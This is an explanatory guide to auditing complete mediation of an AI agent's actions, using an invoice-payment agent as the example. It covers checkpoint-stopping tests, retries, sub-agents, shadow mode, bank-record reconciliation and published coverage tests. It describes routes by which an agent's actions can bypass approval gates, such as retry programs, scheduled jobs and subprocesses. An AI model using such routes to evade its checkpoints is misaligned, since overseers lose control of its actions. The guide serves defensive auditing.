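In the ZeroGate report, Wang recommends calling the destination directly from the agent's "actual credential context", meaning the account, files, stored credentials and network connection available to the agent's own programs. Calling it from an engineer's laptop is not a substitute, because the engineer may have more or less access than the agent.

For the invoice agent, the auditor runs a small test program under the agent's account. The program sends the test bank an order to pay one cent to another of the company's accounts, without contacting the payment server. The attempt should fail, and the auditor should record what stopped it. If the firewall blocked the connection, the test hasn't shown whether the bank would reject the credential. The auditor should then open the firewall in the copy and try again, because otherwise the company would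 be relying on a second barrier that nobody has tested.

The auditor also needs to test the payment server by sending it a request with no permit, one with a used permit and one with a permit for a different payment. The server should refuse all three.

A payment that succeeds proves that a route exists. One that fails rules out only that route, from that account, in that configuration.

Wang concedes that ZeroGate's research setup does not achieve complete mediation if the program holding the privileged credential is malicious. The service that performs the action checks a receipt from the caller but cannot independently confirm that the gate recorded the approval. Wang works for the company behind ZeroGate and proposes these deployment tests without reporting results. The tests are still sound, since anyone can repeat them and a failure is easy to recognise.

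### Stopping the checkpoint

In the copy, the auditor notes the last payment the server released, then stops the checkpoint and leaves everything else running, including the agent, the scheduled job, the queues and any program that resends failed requests. If a new payment then reaches the test bank, it didn't need a verdict. Unlike a direct attempt, this test can reveal a route the auditor hasn't thought of.

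It helps to stop the parts one at a time. With only the decision point down, the payment server should refuse any payment that doesn't already have a valid permit. With the payment server down too, nothing should reach the bank. Some actions may properly continue, so the auditor should record the expected result for every protected effect before the test. For example, the invoice company chose to let exchange-rate lookups fail open, but a change to a supplier's bank details should be blocked.

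The waiting time depends on how often the jobs run. An hour is too short to catch a job that runs on the last day of the month, so the auditor should start such jobs by hand. The auditor should also restart the checkpoint and confirm that queued requests go to the approvers and that none go straight to the bank.

The auditor has to look for effects at the bank itself. In one of Wang's tests, the tester killed a program after ZeroGate had approved a write but before the program sent it. The service responsible for the write had no record of it. Wang notes that the missing record alone would not have ruled out a write, because the service could have stored the data and then failed to record the write.

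This test misses routes that nothing used while the checkpoint was down. It also misses routes that depend on a real approval, such as when a program gets approval for one payment and sends another. Finding that second kind requires the altered-payment tests, in which the auditor changes the amount or account after approval and checks whether the server refuses the payment.

### Workers, retries and sub-agents

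A background worker often has its own account and credentials, so a failed attempt from the agent's account doesn't show what the worker can do. The auditor therefore repeats the direct attempt from the account of every program the agent can start or influence. If the agent can write to a worker's queue or input file, the auditor also uses the agent's account to place a request there and checks whether the worker obtains a verdict before acting on the request.

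To test retries, the auditor can approve a test payment, make the test bank fail to answer, remove the supplier from the register and let the retry program run. The second attempt should fail because the approval no longer holds. Several workers may also try to use one approval at once. Wang tested this by starting eight processes with the same single-use pass, and ZeroGate admitted only one.

Testers should start a sub-agent the same way the main agent does in ordinary work, because one built by hand may receive different tools and credentials. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that passing requests between agents without a new authorisation check could lead to unauthorised actions. Explicit checks prevented those actions in the configurations they tested.

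### Running the checkpoint without blocking

Before enforcing a policy, a company can run its checkpoint in *shadow mode*, where the checkpoint records what it would have decided but lets every action through. Wang recommends this as a way to find missing adapters, the code that describes a program's requests to the checkpoint. If a payment appears in the bank's records but not in the shadow log, some program lacks its adapter. The company also learns how many legitimate payments the policy would have refused.

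Shadow mode doesn't block any actions, and it can't show that the checkpoint would have stopped one, because a program may report each payment to the checkpoint and still ignore the answer. Wang therefore wants companies to report shadow results separately from enforced ones, and to exclude routes they only observe from any claim about enforcement. Companies have to turn enforcement on before they can run the direct and stopped-checkpoint tests.

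### Comparing the bank's records with the log

Suppose the bank's records for a month list 10,000 payments from the company's account. For 9,988 of them, the approval log has an entry with the same account, amount, currency and reference. The other 12 have no matching entry and need an explanation.

An auditor who compared only the totals could have missed the 12 payments without approvals. If 12 approvals never led to a payment, perhaps because the server crashed after using the permit, the log would still contain 10,000 approvals for 10,000 payments. The auditor has to match each payment to its own approval, so that a single approval can't account for two payments.

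The 12 might turn out as follows:

| Payments | What the auditor finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two directors made them while the checkpoint was down and wrote down the reasons | Permitted emergency access |
| 3 | The approvals are in the previous month's log | No gap |
| 2 | Each repeats a payment whose approval the server had already used | The retry program doesn't return to the checkpoint |
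| 2 | The old scheduled job sent them | The job still has a way to reach the bank |

Eight of the payments are in order, and the other four show that two routes are open. These routes matter even at a rate of four in 10,000, because either could have carried a much larger payment to the wrong account. The company should close both routes and find out why the stopped-checkpoint test missed them.

The auditor should get the bank's records directly from the bank, because the agent can change records in the accounting system. The agent must not be able to write to the approval log. The auditor should also compare account numbers, because if the records are matched only on supplier and amount, a payment to a changed account number will seem to have been approved.

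Wang made this kind of comparison after the ZeroGate storage tests. A separate program downloaded all 4,800 stored files and confirmed that their contents matched the approved requests. To find actions that nobody approved, an auditor has to start from the destination's records and look for each one in the log, because a comparison that starts from the log can only confirm that the logged actions happened.

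This method uses real activity and doesn't require the auditor to guess a route, so it belongs in the company's daily routine. But it can find a route only after something has used that route, and it works only where the resource keeps an independent record. A bank keeps one, but a shared folder may not record who deleted a file.

### What a clean series of trials can establish

An auditor may also test a random sample of actions and find no bypass. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of revealing one, the probability of finding none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

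p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a bypass, the upper bound on the bypass rate is about 1%. At 10,000 payments a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 unapproved payments. If the true rate were 12 in 10,000, the auditor would have a 70% chance of finding no bypass in 300 trials. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a bypass.

The bound applies only to the kinds of route the auditor sampled. If all 300 trials were calls to the payment tool, the bound doesn't cover the scheduled job. Repeating one test 300 times doesn't justify the bound, because software that blocks a request once will usually block it every time.

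Wang's tests of ZeroGate's decision rules show how the upper limit on the error rate depends on which tests count as independent. The gate wrongly allowed none of the 1,360 requests it should have stopped, which gives an upper limit of 0.28% by the method Wang used. But those requests came from 68 basic scenarios, each adapted to four kinds of work and repeated five times. If only the 68 scenarios count as independent, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 4.3%. Wang warns that the 0.28% figure doesn't limit the error rate in real use, because the test cases were related to one another and weren't a random sample of real attacks.

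Random trials also poorly model an agent that tries whatever might finish its task, because a single open route can matter much more than its share of the sample suggests. A complete list of routes is therefore more useful to the auditor than more trials on the familiar ones.

### Three published audits

Three projects have reported tests of their own coverage in enough detail for readers to interpret the numbers. None of these tests is an independent audit.

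Li and colleagues ran 1,628 test cases against the parts of SpecHarness that they hoped to declare closed, meaning that every path to the same effect is governed or denied. The system handled 1,617 correctly, and the other 11 were bypasses. All 880 cases involving direct access, malformed requests, or expired or wrongly scoped permits passed, so an audit limited to those cases would have found no bypasses. All 11 bypasses came from the other 748 cases, which used subprocesses, alternative paths, fallback paths and unusual forms of file path. The subprocess cases did worst, with 4 bypasses in 132 cases.

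Li and colleagues rightly excluded every path or surface with a bypass from their promise to prevent forbidden actions, and they report no unresolved bypasses on the surfaces the promise covers. But they used the same cases to find the weak surfaces and to clear the others, so a fresh set of cases would be a stronger check.

The SpecHarness paper also reports that of the 250 requirements the system took from task instructions and treated as binding, 110 (44%) came under preventive control. SpecHarness checks the other 140 only after the action has taken effect. These requirements are not routes or test cases, and one surface can support several of them, so the 44% is not the share of routes that are closed.

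Son originally claimed that Governed MCP had "123 paths, 100% mediated". In the July 2026 revision, Son withdrew the claim after rebuilding the test program, which now lists 59 paths from agents to the system:

| Kind of path | Paths | Mediated | No verdict needed | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available inside the agent's sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
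| System calls by ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no verdict only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. Of the 49 that need one, 43 (88%) are mediated. The other six let programs store data, fetch it or exchange messages without a verdict. According to Son, code in the agent's sandbox can't make system calls, so these gaps seem to matter mainly for programs that run outside the sandbox.

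The revised claim is narrower but much more useful, because Son names the kinds of path that were counted, lists the exceptions and says which later version should close them. Still, the test program covers only synchronous paths, where the caller waits for the result, and the figures come from one run by the system's only author. For the 20 MCP tools, the program requested a verdict from the gateway without running the tool, though a separate set of tests made real calls through the gateway. The argument also depends on the sandbox working correctly.

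*Metis* tested its permission check on one authorised and one unauthorised change through each of five routes: the built-in file tool, the shell, an alias for a tool, an MCP tool and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. All ten decisions were correct. The test only requested decisions and never carried out an action, so it doesn't show that each route waits for the check's decision before acting.

The sample is also tiny, with only five cases testing whether the check would refuse something. Even if those cases had been random trials, the upper bound on the error rate would be 45%. *Metis* acknowledges this and lists studies that are still needed, including one that would attempt the same change through each route in a sandbox and compare the decision with what happened.

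Its ordinary software tests show how a high number of passes can mislead. Of the tests that ran to completion, 4,998 passed and 2 failed, but they exercised only 63.5% of the measured code, and the measurement left out six packages. A route around the checkpoint in code the tests didn't run would not have affected the result.

### Testing again after a change

An audit, like closure, holds for only one configuration. SpecHarness records the version of every file, setting and program that each of its own results depends on, and marks the result as out of date when any of them changes. Li and colleagues deliberately made 248 such changes, and the system withdrew all 595 affected results until it could check them again.

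The company can do the same with its audit. With each result, it should record the versions of the harness, tools, policy and payment server, along with the credentials and permissions in force. A new tool or release invalidates the results that depend on what it changed, and so does a smaller change, such as a new credential or access to another folder.

The direct attempt takes seconds, so the company can run it automatically with every release. Stopping the checkpoint in the copy takes longer, but a script can do that too. For each new tool, a person also has to decide which protected effects it can produce and add its routes to the list.

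### Evidence for a claim of complete mediation

A supplier or an internal team that claims complete mediation should be able to give the auditor the following:

- A list of the protected effects and of every known route to each, marked as governed, denied, open or unknown. A percentage should come with its unit and the full count behind it.
- The method used to find the routes, including the parts of the system that nobody searched.
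- Results of direct attempts from the real accounts of the agent, its workers and its sub-agents, together with the controls that show the tests could have succeeded.
- Results with the checkpoint stopped, taken from the resource's own records.
- Tests that carried out actions, kept separate from tests that only asked for a verdict and from shadow results.
- A one-to-one comparison of the resource's records with the approval log over a stated period, with an explanation for every exception.
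- The exact version tested, the people who ran the tests and their connection to the product, and the changes that would make the results invalid.

Wang would halt a deployment for any unexplained bypass, however rare, until someone investigates it. That seems right for payments, because the auditor can't estimate the harm from a route that nobody understands.

The claim should be narrow enough to check. The invoice company might state that it knows of five routes to a supplier payment in its current release: three governed (the payment tool, the scheduled job and a change of bank details) and two denied (the bank's website and a command that contacts the bank). It should add that the claim does not cover the directors' emergency payments and that the list expires when anyone gives the agent a new tool, credential or folder.
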